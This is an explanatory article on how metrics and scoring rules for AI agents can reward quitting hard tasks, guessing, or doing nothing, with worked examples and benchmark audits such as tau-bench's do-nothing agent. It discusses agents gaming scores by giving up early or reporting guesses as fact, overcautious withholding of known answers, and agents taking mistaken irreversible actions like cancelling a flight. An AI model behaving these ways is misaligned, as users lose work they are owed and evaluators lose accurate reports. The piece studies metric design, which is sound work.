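# How Metrics for AI Agents Can Reward Giving Up on Hard Tasks

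## What the metrics count and how an agent can raise them by giving up

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a goal by taking actions. It runs commands, opens web pages, edits files or calls other software, then reads the result and picks the next step. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a shared system, HAL, for testing such agents. The paper notes that a single run often uses hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), and that an agent can get stuck in a loop or fail catastrophically along the way.

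People who build or buy agents judge them by a few summary numbers: the share of tasks completed, the accuracy of the work, how often a user had to step in, and what a run cost. Because of how they are calculated, some of these numbers improve when an agent declines a hard task or fails at it quickly, whether or not any agent has behaved this way. Showing that an agent gives up *because* of a metric requires evidence about how its developers trained or chose it.

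### Five ways a task can end

An assigned task is any task that someone hands to the agent, whether or not the agent tries it. It ends in one of five ways:

- Success: the agent delivers what the user asked for.
- Wrong result: the agent delivers something that fails the check, or spends its whole budget of time, steps or money and has nothing to show for it.
- Warranted abstention: the agent stops because the task is impossible, forbidden or too poorly specified to do safely.
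- Giving up: the agent stops on a task that it had a real chance of completing.
- Excluded run: the run never properly enters the count, because the software crashed, say, or because the grader never ran.

An agent can stop openly or silently. In an *abstention*, it says that it will not or cannot do the task, or hands the task back. In an *early failure*, it starts work and then stops without a result, long before its budget runs out. *SkillHorizon* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026) recorded many apparent early failures. It gave five models 1,050 tasks in simulated businesses, all of which a scripted program had already completed, and allowed more tool calls than the script had needed. On the smallest tasks, 2.4% of the failed final answers came from runs that had met under a quarter of their goals and still had over half of their tool calls left. On the largest tasks, the share was 54.0%.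 Although the script could complete every task, some may still have been too hard for a given model. On the largest tasks, Grok 4.6 succeeded 52.4% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 1.9%, so an early stop by Grok is much more likely to be a case of giving up than one by GPT-5.6 Sol.

Excluded runs can be mistaken for other outcomes. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, re-examined HAL's records for a simulated airline help desk, where the grader runs only once a conversation formally ends. HAL's general-purpose agent often signed off without triggering that ending, so the grader scored only 51% of its conversations and the system stored the rest as failures. Grading every conversation raised the agent's accuracy from 0.30 to 0.43 on the tasks that touch the airline's database. The ungraded conversations had stopped after a median of nine actions, far short of any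 step limit, so in a log they would look much like early failures, even though some had solved the task. Liu recommends publishing the graded fraction next to the score.

### What each number leaves out

*Success per assigned task* divides successes by all assigned tasks, counting abstentions and early failures as non-successes. On a fixed set of tasks with a sound grader, an agent cannot raise it by giving up, because a dropped task stays in the denominator and adds no success. However, the metric treats all non-successes alike. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) relays a complaint from Kapoor and colleagues that graders of web agents give a zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card.

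*Accuracy among attempted tasks* is the number of successes divided by the number of tasks attempted, so tasks the agent declines don't count. It does not measure *coverage*, the share of assigned tasks that the agent attempts. An agent with 90% accuracy may have attempted nearly every task, or attempted ten and declined a thousand. An early failure still counts as an attempt, so an agent gains from quitting quickly only if the task is recorded as "not attempted".

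*First-attempt success* is the share of tasks that the agent completes without a retry or a correction by the user. Nothing after the first attempt counts, so an agent that finishes after one short hint scores the same on that task as an agent that never finishes.

The *redirect count* is how often a user corrects, redirects or takes over from the agent, per task or per session. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a falling rate of this kind among the company's own staff. The count doesn't measure whether the work got done, and an agent that has already stopped leaves the user nothing to correct.

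*Average cost per run* divides total spending by the number of runs, regardless of what the runs achieved, so quitting early almost always lowers it. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that saves computation by reading a model's internal activations in the first few rounds and aborting runs it predicts will fail. In the paper's best case, a small model playing a text-based crafting game, the monitor cut generated tokens by 60.2% while aiming to keep 90% of the runs that would have succeeded. An operator might well accept that trade, but average cost per run shows only the saving. It leaves out the lost successes, which could be up to a tenth of the runs that would have succeeded if the monitor meets its target.

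### One hundred tasks, two agents

In a hypothetical example, two agents get the same 100 feasible tasks, 60 easy and 40 hard. Agent A tries them all and solves 54 easy tasks and 12 hard ones. Its users redirect it an average of 0.2 times per easy task and 3 times per hard task. Agent B performs the same on the easy tasks but immediately quits every hard one.

B scores better than A on both accuracy among attempted tasks and redirects per task, even though it completes 12 fewer tasks. A attempted all 100 tasks and solved 66, or 66%. B attempted only 60 and solved 54, or 90%. A's users made 12 redirects on easy tasks and 120 on hard ones, an average of 1.32 across the 100 tasks. B's users also made 12 on easy tasks but none on hard ones, an average of 0.12 across the same 100 tasks.

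To calculate the other measures, suppose that 48 of the successes on easy tasks and 3 of A's successes on hard tasks came on the first try. Suppose also that a run costs $1 on an easy task and $5 on a hard one, and that an immediate refusal costs 10 cents.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 66 | 54 |
| Coverage | 100% | 60% |
| Success per assigned task | 66% | 54% |
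| Accuracy among attempted tasks | 66% | 90% |
| Redirects per task | 1.32 | 0.12 |
| First-attempt success, all assigned tasks counted | 51% | 48% |
| First-attempt success, abstentions dropped | 51% | 80% |
| Average cost per run | $2.60 | $0.64 |

The log could arguably count a redirect whenever a user gets a task back, since the user has in effect taken over. That would add 40 to B's total and bring its rate to 0.52, still less than half of A's. A single hand-back would raise the rate less than three corrections do, even when the corrections lead to a finished task.

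Cost metrics can also reward giving up. Dividing total cost by successes instead of runs still makes B look better, at $1.19 per success against A's $3.94, because B misses out on the expensive successes. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines the measure for one problem at a time, as the expected cost of an attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. For a typical hard task in the example, A's cost is $5 divided by 0.3, or about $16.67, while B's is infinite because its chance of success is zero. Dividing by successes therefore helps only if easy and hard tasks are calculated separately.

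### First-attempt success under four counting rules

First-attempt success does not reward giving up when every assigned task is counted. If an agent has probability *p* of completing a task on its first try, trying adds *p* to the expected number of first-attempt successes, while quitting adds zero and leaves the denominator the same. Quitting therefore lowers the expected rate unless *p* is zero, in which case it makes no difference. This is why B scores 48% and A scores 51%. The gap is small only because A seldom solves a hard task without help.

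The protection depends on the bookkeeping, and it can fail by four routes.

- Whoever computes the rate drops abstentions. B's 48 first-try successes then stand over 60 tasks instead of 100, and its rate jumps to 80%.
- The log records a retry as a new task. Give two agents ten tasks each. One keeps working, needs a single correction every time and finishes all ten, for a first-attempt rate of zero. The other quits each task at once, the user opens a new session with a fuller request, and the agent finishes. The log now holds twenty tasks and ten first-attempt successes, a rate of 50%.
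- Users stop assigning hard tasks. After a month of refusals B's users may keep the hard work for themselves and give B 100 easy tasks. Its first-attempt success climbs to 80% although B has not changed at all. Success per assigned task climbs too, from 54% to 90%, so counting every assigned task is no defence here.
- The grader passes a well-explained refusal. In the example B pulls ahead, 52 to 51, as soon as the grader accepts four of its forty refusals. A grader can make this kind of mistake without reading any explanation: on the airline benchmark, as Liu describes it, a task whose reference solution only reads the database passes whenever the agent leaves the database as it was.

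An analyst can find dropped abstentions and relabelled retries in the raw log, and can find a grader's errors by re-reading a sample of its verdicts. Tasks that users never assigned are harder to recover because the agent has no record of them.

### A misleading number and a changed agent

The general worry about such measures is known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart first stated it in 1975, writing about monetary policy, where he said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities.

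The law is about pressure on a metric, but a metric can be misleading without that pressure. A manager who sees only the 90% in the table could wrongly conclude that B is the more capable agent, without B having changed its behavior at all. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) names selective reporting as one of the ways benchmark scores stop reflecting ability. Accuracy among attempted tasks has a sort of selective reporting built into its formula, because the agent chooses which tasks count.

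A metric starts to affect what users get once somebody acts on it. Suppose a developer has ten versions of an agent and ships the one with the fewest redirects. If one version happens to quit a lot, users will get that version, even though none of the ten has learned anything about redirects. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes a slower form of this problem on leaderboards. A score may be valid for the systems on which researchers first checked it, but it can become less valid as developers build new systems mainly to raise it.

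Training applies the pressure more directly. The developer sets the training process to maximise the score, or something close to it, so whatever raises the score becomes more frequent. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes deep learning as a process in which the measure is the target by definition. This can happen without the agent scheming against its graders. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves the term "adversarial" for a model that actively manipulates the score, and considers the models in its experiments too weak for that. Quitting early is a much simpler behaviour, and training could favour it simply by selecting for higher scores.

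How bad the result gets depends on how strongly someone optimises the metric. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the term *extremal Goodhart* for what happens when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. This can happen with the redirect count. Among agents that all try their tasks, fewer redirects probably accompany better work, but a program that does nothing gets zero redirects, the lowest possible count. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. If the goal is finished tasks, replacing A with B to gain 24 points of accuracy among attempted tasks is an example of the strong form.

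The table cannot show whether any of this has happened to a real agent. To find out, one would want to compare the same agent before and after developers began using the metric in its training, or compare two versions that differ only in the score their developers used.

### When stopping is the right result

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that most current measures already penalize stopping too much. An agent may earn credit for finishing a task by guessing a missing detail, but none for pausing to ask about it. They call the resulting pressure to carry on regardless *compliance bias*. In one of their examples, a user tells a payroll agent to "give Sarah a bonus" without saying which Sarah, how much or why. They consider a pause justified when the agent lacks information the next action requires, when it cannot confirm the conditions the action depends on, or when the action would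 commit the user to something the user has not approved.

Missing such a moment can harm the user. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) watched agents that were told to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The agents cancelled first, then found no suitable seat and reported this to the user, who was left without a flight.

The measures in the table don't distinguish stops that deserve credit from stops that don't. Suppose the 28 hard tasks that A failed had been impossible. B would then have been right to stop 28 times and would have given up 12 times, and A would have spent $140 on tasks that nobody could do. The figures in the table would all stay the same, because success per assigned task scores both kinds of stop as zero and accuracy among attempted tasks excludes both. Fixing this means deciding which tasks the agent should have attempted, independently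 of what it did.

*AgentAbstain* tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that an agent should carry out one and refuse or query the other. It scores only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always refuses gets zero, as does one that always acts. One that acts at random with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds 25%. Stopping silently does not count as abstaining. The best of the 17 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. Skill at abstaining was largely independent of skill at solving tasks.

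An agent's caution can also be misplaced without the score showing it. In AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents are instructed not to guess. Kapoor and colleagues found in their logs that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes had the information for the correct answer but withheld the answer because it was unsure whether the information was sufficient. This counts as giving up under the definitions above, even though the model was trying to follow its instructions.

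## When a scoring rule makes stopping the better choice

An agent facing a task can try it or stop. The better choice for its score depends on *p*, its chance of completing the task, and on the points the scoring rule gives for a success, a failure and a stop. Under most rules, stopping gives a higher expected score (the average over many tasks with the same *p*) than trying when *p* is below a threshold, and a lower one when *p* is above it.

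Users also have a threshold above which an attempt is worth making. Suppose a finished report saves someone ten hours and a botched one wastes an hour. If *p* is the probability of success, the attempt is worth making when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11 (about 0.09). A scoring rule with a threshold of 0.5 gives the agent a better score for stopping on every task with *p* between 0.09 and 0.5, even though the user would benefit on average from an attempt. A threshold of 0.02 gives the agent a better score for attempting tasks with *p* between 0.02 and 0.09, which the user would rather it skipped.

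### A penalty for wrong results

Suppose a correct result earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong result costs λ points. An attempt succeeds with probability *p* and fails with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected score is *p* − λ(1 − *p*). That is better than the zero for abstaining if

*p* > λ/(1 + λ).

Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to Chow, who published it in 1970 as the optimal "reject rule" for a system that may decline to classify an item. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) rescales the points so that the threshold τ appears directly in them. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a mistake loses τ, and an attempt with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* − τ on average.

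Agents A and B from the hundred-task example show how the penalty affects a ranking. A had 66 successes and 34 failures. B had 54 successes, 6 failures and 40 abstentions, all on hard tasks.

| Penalty λ | Threshold for *p* | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 66 | 54 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 54.7 | 52 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 32 | 48 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −36 | 36 |

A loses its lead when the threshold reaches 0.3, because it completes 30% of the hard tasks. Attempting them raises its total at lower thresholds and reduces it at higher ones.

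Whether B deserves its lead at the higher penalties depends on how much a failure harms the user. If A's failures are software patches that a test suite rejects before anyone installs them, a penalty of 3 is far too harsh and rewards B for giving up. It may be too mild if the failures are payments to the wrong person. Someone still has to choose the penalty, because the formula only converts it into a threshold.

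### Accuracy among attempted tasks has a threshold that moves

With a fixed penalty, the threshold stays the same however well the agent has done so far. When the metric is accuracy among attempted tasks, the threshold is the agent's current accuracy, *S* successes over *N* attempts. If the agent attempts one more task and has probability *p* of completing it, its expected accuracy becomes (*S* + *p*)/(*N* + 1), which is an improvement only if *p* is greater than *S*/*N*.

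B has succeeded in 54 of 60 attempts, an accuracy of 90%. If it tries a task on which it has an 80% chance of success, its expected accuracy falls to 54.8/61, or 89.8%. B therefore has a higher expected score if it skips the task, even though most users would be glad of an 80% chance.

Dropping weak tasks also raises the average chance of success among those that remain, which can push more tasks below the average. Suppose an agent has five tasks, with chances of success of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. If it tries them all, its expected accuracy on attempted tasks is 0.69. Dropping the two tasks below that average, at 0.5 and 0.3, raises its expected accuracy to 0.88. The task at 0.8 is now below average, and dropping it raises the figure to 0.925. The task at 0.9 is then below average too. If the agent drops it and attempts only the task at 0.95, its expected accuracy rises to 0.95, but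 the expected number of finished tasks has fallen from 3.45 to 0.95.

An agent that can see its results as it goes can follow an even simpler policy and stop if its first attempt succeeds. Its accuracy is then 100%, and further attempts can't raise it.

The ratchet comes from leaving out coverage. Moon uses a scale on which a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns the threshold *t* and a wrong answer earns nothing. On that scale, an agent's lead over one that always abstains is

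coverage × (accuracy − *t*).

Here, attempting a task with an 80% chance of success helps the agent's score whenever *t* is below 0.8, even if the agent's accuracy is already 99%. The attempt lowers accuracy slightly but raises coverage enough to make up for it.

### A redirect count alone never favours trying

A redirect count gives no credit for success. Each attempt adds an expected *r* redirects and stopping adds none, so attempting the task never scores better than stopping, however high the probability of success, *p*. Even if the agent is certain to finish after one small correction, attempting the task makes its count worse.

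Counting a handed-back task as one redirect helps a little. Trying a task then scores better than handing it back if *r* is below 1, so in the example the agent would keep the easy tasks, at 0.2 redirects each, and hand back the hard ones, at 3 each. However, the agent's chance of success still doesn't affect the decision.

The score has to include credit for finished work if it is to depend on *p*. Suppose a developer gives *R* points for a finished task and subtracts one for each redirect, with no penalty for handing a task back. Trying then scores better on average than handing the task back if *pR* > *r*. On A's easy tasks, where *p* is 0.9, this holds if *R* is more than about 0.22, but on its hard tasks, where *p* is 0.3, *R* has to be more than 10. With *R* set at 5, the score would reward the agent for handing back every hard task.

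### Charging for each step

Developers often charge an agent a small amount for every step so that it doesn't wander. If the cost is *c* per step, a success earns *R*, and the task takes *n* steps on average, trying pays if

*pR* > *cn*.

With *R* = 1, *c* = 0.01 and *n* = 60, the threshold is 0.6. A 20-step task has a threshold of 0.2, while a task of 100 steps or more isn't worth attempting even if success is certain. The charge therefore discourages long tasks most, and these also tend to be the hard ones.

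Steps cost money, and if each one costs a hundredth of what the finished task is worth, stopping a 60-step task at *p* = 0.5 is the right decision. But the developer may have picked *c* for convenience. If a step actually costs a thousandth of the task's value, the user would want the agent to continue whenever *p* is above 0.06, and the agent still scores better by giving up whenever *p* is between 0.06 and 0.6.

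A step cost can also produce early failures. The penalty for steps already taken has no bearing on whether to continue, so the decision partway through depends on the number of steps left and the agent's latest estimate of *p*. Suppose every task takes 60 steps, and half are promising, with a 90% chance of success, while the other half have a 30% chance. After ten steps, the agent can tell which kind it has. The remaining 50 steps would subtract 0.5 from the score, so the agent scores higher on average if it finishes the promising tasks and abandons the others.

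An agent that always carried on would complete 60% of these tasks but average a score of zero, because step penalties of 0.6 points per task would cancel its average reward of 0.6. The agent that quits after ten steps averages 0.1 points per task but completes only 45%. Its coverage is still 100% because it attempts every task. Three in ten of the tasks it abandons would have succeeded if it had continued, though each decision to quit looks reasonable given the task's poor prospects.

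### Early endings in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, met this problem well before anyone built agents from language models. Training happens in episodes. An episode ends when the program reaches a goal, fails or runs out of time, and by convention the reward after that is zero. If every step brings a negative reward, the program does best by ending the episode as soon as it can.

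*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes the effect in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert from recorded demonstrations. A second program, the discriminator, estimates the probability *D* that a given move came from the expert. One common method sets the reward for each step at log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which is negative whenever *D* is below one half. Early in training, the learner's moves are easy to distinguish from the expert's, so *D* is low. At *D* = 0.1, the reward is about −2.2 per step, so another hundred steps would lower the total by about 220 points, while ending the episode would leave it unchanged. Kostrikov and colleagues report that learners commonly ended episodes early instead of trying to imitate the expert.

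Another common reward, −log(1 − *D*), is never negative and has the opposite fault. In the paper's small example, the expert goes straight from a start through a middle point to a goal and collects about 0.77 points. A learner that steps back from the middle to the start, then repeats the route and finishes, collects about 1.06. The learner gains by going in circles, a behaviour Ng and colleagues described in 1999.

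One of the paper's experiments tests the effect of the reward's sign alone. The researchers replaced the discriminator with one that gave *D* = 0.5 for every move, so the learner received the same positive reward at each step and no information about the expert. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it still reached about a third of the expert's score, simply because staying in the episode earned more reward. These were small programs controlling simulated robots, so we can infer little from the result about how readily a language model would learn to quit. The experiment does show that the reward for ending an episode can shape behaviour even when nobody chose that reward deliberately.

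To fix this, they learned a value for the end of an episode from the demonstrations instead of treating it as zero. For an agent doing office work or coding, a cruder equivalent would be to deduct *F* points for every task that ends without success, whether the agent quit or ran to the end. Trying then has the higher expected score if *p*(*R* + *F*) > *cn*. In the 60-step example, setting *F* to 1 lowers the threshold for *p* from 0.6 to 0.3. But the deduction also applies when an agent is right to abstain, which gives it more reason to continue with a task it ought to refuse.

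### Step costs and "unknown" answers in OpenSec

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) describes a training environment that has both a penalty for each step and a penalty of this sort. In it, an agent responds to a simulated cyberattack. The agent reads logs, alerts and emails, and files a report on what happened. It can also isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's account. By default, it has 15 steps.

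The agent earns 1 point for each field it identifies correctly, and loses 0.5 points for each "unknown" and 0.1 points for each step. Changing an "unknown" to a correct answer therefore adds 1.5 points, which equals the penalty for 15 steps. An episode has a default limit of 15 steps, so the step penalty alone never makes it better to leave a field "unknown" if further investigation is sure to resolve it.

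Investigation is seldom sure to work. If it has a chance *p* of finding the answer and the agent otherwise writes "unknown", it is worth up to 15*p* steps. At *p* = 0.6 that is nine steps, and at *p* = 0.2 only three. Without the charge for "unknown", the limits would be six steps and two. (A single log query may settle several fields at once, which would justify more.)

This calculation assumes that an agent without the answer admits it. Barnes lists no penalty for a wrong field, and if a wrong field scores zero, a guess always beats "unknown" by at least half a point. Investigating should then be compared with guessing. An agent with a 40% chance of guessing right gains only 0.6 points by making certain, which is worth six steps instead of fifteen. The weights would therefore reward it for cutting its investigation short and reporting a guess as fact. A large enough penalty for wrong fields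 would fix this. At 2 points, guessing would beat "unknown" only if the agent had more than a 50% chance of being right.

The weights for defensive actions also favour acting. A correct containment action, such as isolating a machine the attacker controls, earns 1 point. A mistaken one loses 0.5 points, up to a cap for each category of action. After the 0.1-point step penalty, acting raises the expected score if *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) > 0.1, or *p* > 0.4, where *p* is the probability that the action is correct. Once the agent has hit the cap, further mistakes in that category lose no points and the threshold falls to 0.1. Failing to contain the attack carries no penalty, which Barnes describes as a deliberate choice for an early stage of training.

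Barnes ran four existing models through 40 simulated incidents. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2 took containment action in every incident and made at least one mistaken intervention in 90% to 97% of them. Their average total scores ranged from 2.99 to 3.46. Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in 85% of incidents, made at least one mistaken intervention in 72%, and had the lowest average score, 2.76. None of these models had been trained on OpenSec's scoring weights, so the weights didn't cause the behaviour. But anyone who chose a model by its total score would have picked one of the three that acted every time. An agent that filed a report full of unknowns on its first step would have scored below zero.

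OpenSec illustrates that a per-step penalty doesn't automatically make agents give up, since the other reward weights can easily outweigh it. In a preliminary training run with these rewards, a small model ended up filing a report in only 25% of episodes. Barnes takes this as a sign of trouble in the reward design, but the run doesn't establish which weight was responsible.

### Grading by accuracy alone rewards guessing

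The gap in how OpenSec treats wrong answers is common elsewhere. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because most tests reward them for it. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, "I don't know" always scores 0, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score. Someone asked for a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, and under this grading should always name a date.

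Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for saying "I don't know." One of the nine is SWE-bench, which tests whether software patches pass a set of checks.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed successor paper, shows how this can affect a ranking. It reports results for two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong, but it was still slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate, so its earlier deficit came from abstaining rather than from weaker factual knowledge.

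A scoring rule can reward either trying too much or giving up too easily, depending on λ, which sets the threshold at λ/(1 + λ). Accuracy grading sets λ at zero, so the threshold is zero and attempting a task improves the expected score even when success is very unlikely. As λ grows, the threshold approaches 1 and only near-certain tasks are worth trying. The user's threshold is usually between these extremes. In the ten-hour report example, it was 0.09, which corresponds to a λ of 0.1. Any smaller penalty rewards some guesses the user doesn't want, and any larger one rewards giving up on some tasks the user wants attempted.

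For an agent, the step cost belongs in the same formula. If a success earns 1 point, trying pays if

*p* > (λ + *cn*)/(1 + λ).

Answering a factual question takes very few steps, so the threshold is close to zero when there is no penalty for errors, as Kalai and colleagues describe. If the scoring rule deducts 0.01 points per step, a 60-step task has a threshold of 0.6 even with no penalty for errors, and 0.8 if the rule also deducts 1 point for a wrong result. The same scoring rule can therefore encourage an agent to guess on short tasks and give up on long ones.

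Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the confidence threshold. Each question would come with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than, say, 75% confident, and would list the points for a right answer, a wrong one and an "I don't know". For a threshold *t*, the penalty for a wrong answer is *t*/(1 − *t*), which is 1 at 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 at 0.75, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) The evaluator can create the same incentive without a penalty by awarding *t* points for abstaining. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

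The argument for stating the threshold is that one test can then cover several situations. A good model would guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when they are heavily penalized. If the penalty is hidden, the model has to guess how cautious to be. Kalai and colleagues tried stating the scoring rule in 2026, using a simple method for reducing errors in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the method cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer judging by accuracy would have rejected it. With the scoring rule stated, a version of the method improved the scores of all four models they tested, whatever the penalty.

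A weakness of stated thresholds, which the 2026 paper acknowledges, is that real users rarely specify one. Someone who asks an agent to repair a program doesn't tell it to stop if its chance of success is below 40%. The evaluator has to choose the threshold instead, and if it is too high, the test will reward giving up just as a hidden penalty would.

### Does the agent know its chances?

All these thresholds apply to *p*, the agent's real chance of success. They show which choice would raise the score, but not whether an agent can estimate *p* well enough to make that choice. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes the same limit in its own scoring rule, which gives a model an incentive but doesn't tell it how likely it is to succeed.

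Evidence from factual questions suggests that models respond to a scoring rule but don't calculate precisely when to abstain. The four frontier models in the 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more often as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four were so overconfident that their scores were negative, and they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Overconfidence makes an agent less likely to give up. If it estimates a 70% chance of success when the true chance is 50%, it will continue with a task that it should drop under a threshold of 0.6.

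Moon separates three requirements for following a threshold: a model must have abstention available as a reply, apply the threshold to a probability, and have a usable estimate of that probability. Moon tested them on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, small by current standards. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point, so the models responded to how the prompt offered abstention but hardly at all to the threshold.

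Moon then told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they didn't have to estimate anything. On a scale where a perfect rule-follower scores 1 and a model that ignores the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.037. They failed to compare two numbers they had been given, so a poor sense of their own chances cannot fully explain their behavior.

Other work suggests that the link between confidence and stopping varies with the set-up. In one phase of *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), models could decline multiple-choice questions without a stated threshold, and the researchers inferred from their choices the confidence level at which each model was equally likely to answer or abstain. The study also gave models an explicit threshold. Moon reports that large models abstained more as that threshold rose but did not follow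 it closely, with GPT-4o abstaining on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) instead states a penalty in the prompt, and Moon reports that abstention rates there stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose. Training might make models respond more closely to stated thresholds and penalties, although *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier failures to train one model to follow any threshold a user might set.

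These studies used short questions. An agent on a long task sees test results and error messages that should improve its estimate of *p*, but it must also judge how many steps remain, which it could get wrong.

How well an agent must estimate its chance of success, *p*, to gain from stopping depends on the score. Improving a redirect count takes no estimate, because refusing everything works. To raise accuracy among attempted tasks, an agent only has to rank its tasks roughly from surest to least sure. Under a score that penalizes each step, a crude habit of quitting whenever a task looks long could bring in much of the available gain, and training might reinforce that habit without the agent ever representing its chance of success. But to gain from a 0.6 threshold by judging each task individually, an agent would have to distinguish a 50% chance of success from a 70% chance partway through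 the work. Only experiments on agents can establish whether any of them do.

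## What audits of agent benchmarks found

If the grader is sound, an agent can't raise its success rate across a fixed set of assigned tasks by giving up on some of them. Auditors test the grader by looking for ways to pass tasks without doing them. Their simplest tool is a do-nothing agent, which takes no action or returns an empty answer, so any points it scores are for inaction.

### How an empty reply passes a τ-bench task

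*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates a customer-service desk with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. A language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent gets a policy document and a set of tools. In the airline version, six of the 13 tools can change the company's database.

When the conversation ends, the grader compares the final database with a target, which is the starting database plus any changes the reference solution makes. It also searches the agent's messages for any text the task requires. The agent scores 1 if both checks pass and 0 otherwise.

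Checking both the records and what the agent tells the customer works well when the task calls for a change. In one retail task, the correct outcome is that the customer returns a water bottle and learns how much money two options would save. An agent passes only if it records that return, changes nothing else and mentions both amounts, so an agent that does nothing fails both checks.

Suppose a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get the money back. The agent should look up the booking, see that the policy forbids a refund, and refuse. The reference solution changes nothing, so the target database is identical to the starting one. The task also lists no required text, so the second check passes automatically. An agent that returns an empty reply leaves the database unchanged and gets full marks, just like one that looked up the fare and explained the rule.

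*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that does nothing on τ-bench. The agent passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks. In the original τ-bench paper, an agent based on GPT-4o passed about 35% of the airline tasks. Another trivial agent, which sent the customer the entire database, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because some of the required text came straight from the database.

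Yao and colleagues had warned that an agent might get full marks without handling the conversation successfully. They had in mind an agent that does too much, such as one that issues a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

If an agent can't tell whether a task requires a change, doing nothing gives it a 38% chance of passing. Trying gives it a higher expected score only if its chance of passing that way is above 38%, or above 6% on the retail tasks. The flaw doesn't reward an agent for quitting a task that it knows requires a change, since quitting still scores zero.

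### Real agents against the do-nothing agent

Some real agents have scored below the do-nothing agent's 38% on the airline tasks. Princeton's public leaderboard, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists 13 agents with scores from 21.3% to 58.8%, and the do-nothing agent would rank tenth if added.

An agent that does nothing scores 38% with τ-bench's grader, and at least seven of 14 runs on HAL scored lower. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% for about $180, GPT-5 30% for $53 and DeepSeek R1 10% for $30. Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost and include a point at zero accuracy and zero cost, because an operator can always choose not to deploy an agent. With τ-bench's grader, however, the do-nothing agent would get its 38% for almost no money, beating those seven runs on both accuracy and cost. This comparison is rough, since Liu found that HAL stored many ungraded conversations as failures,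 and its software might not have graded a do-nothing agent either.

Doing nothing compares even better on pass^k, τ-bench's measure of reliability, which is the chance that an agent passes the same task on all *k* attempts. A do-nothing agent behaves identically every time, so it scores 38% for any *k*. An agent with an 80% chance of passing each task on each independent attempt would score about 33% at *k* = 5, because 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

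In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models averaged a pass^5 of 20.8% on the 50 airline tasks, little more than half of what an empty program would score.

Faulty tasks explain much of that low average. Kirgis and colleagues found problems in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had answers inconsistent with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Excluding those tasks raised the average to 40.0%.

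### What the repairs left alone

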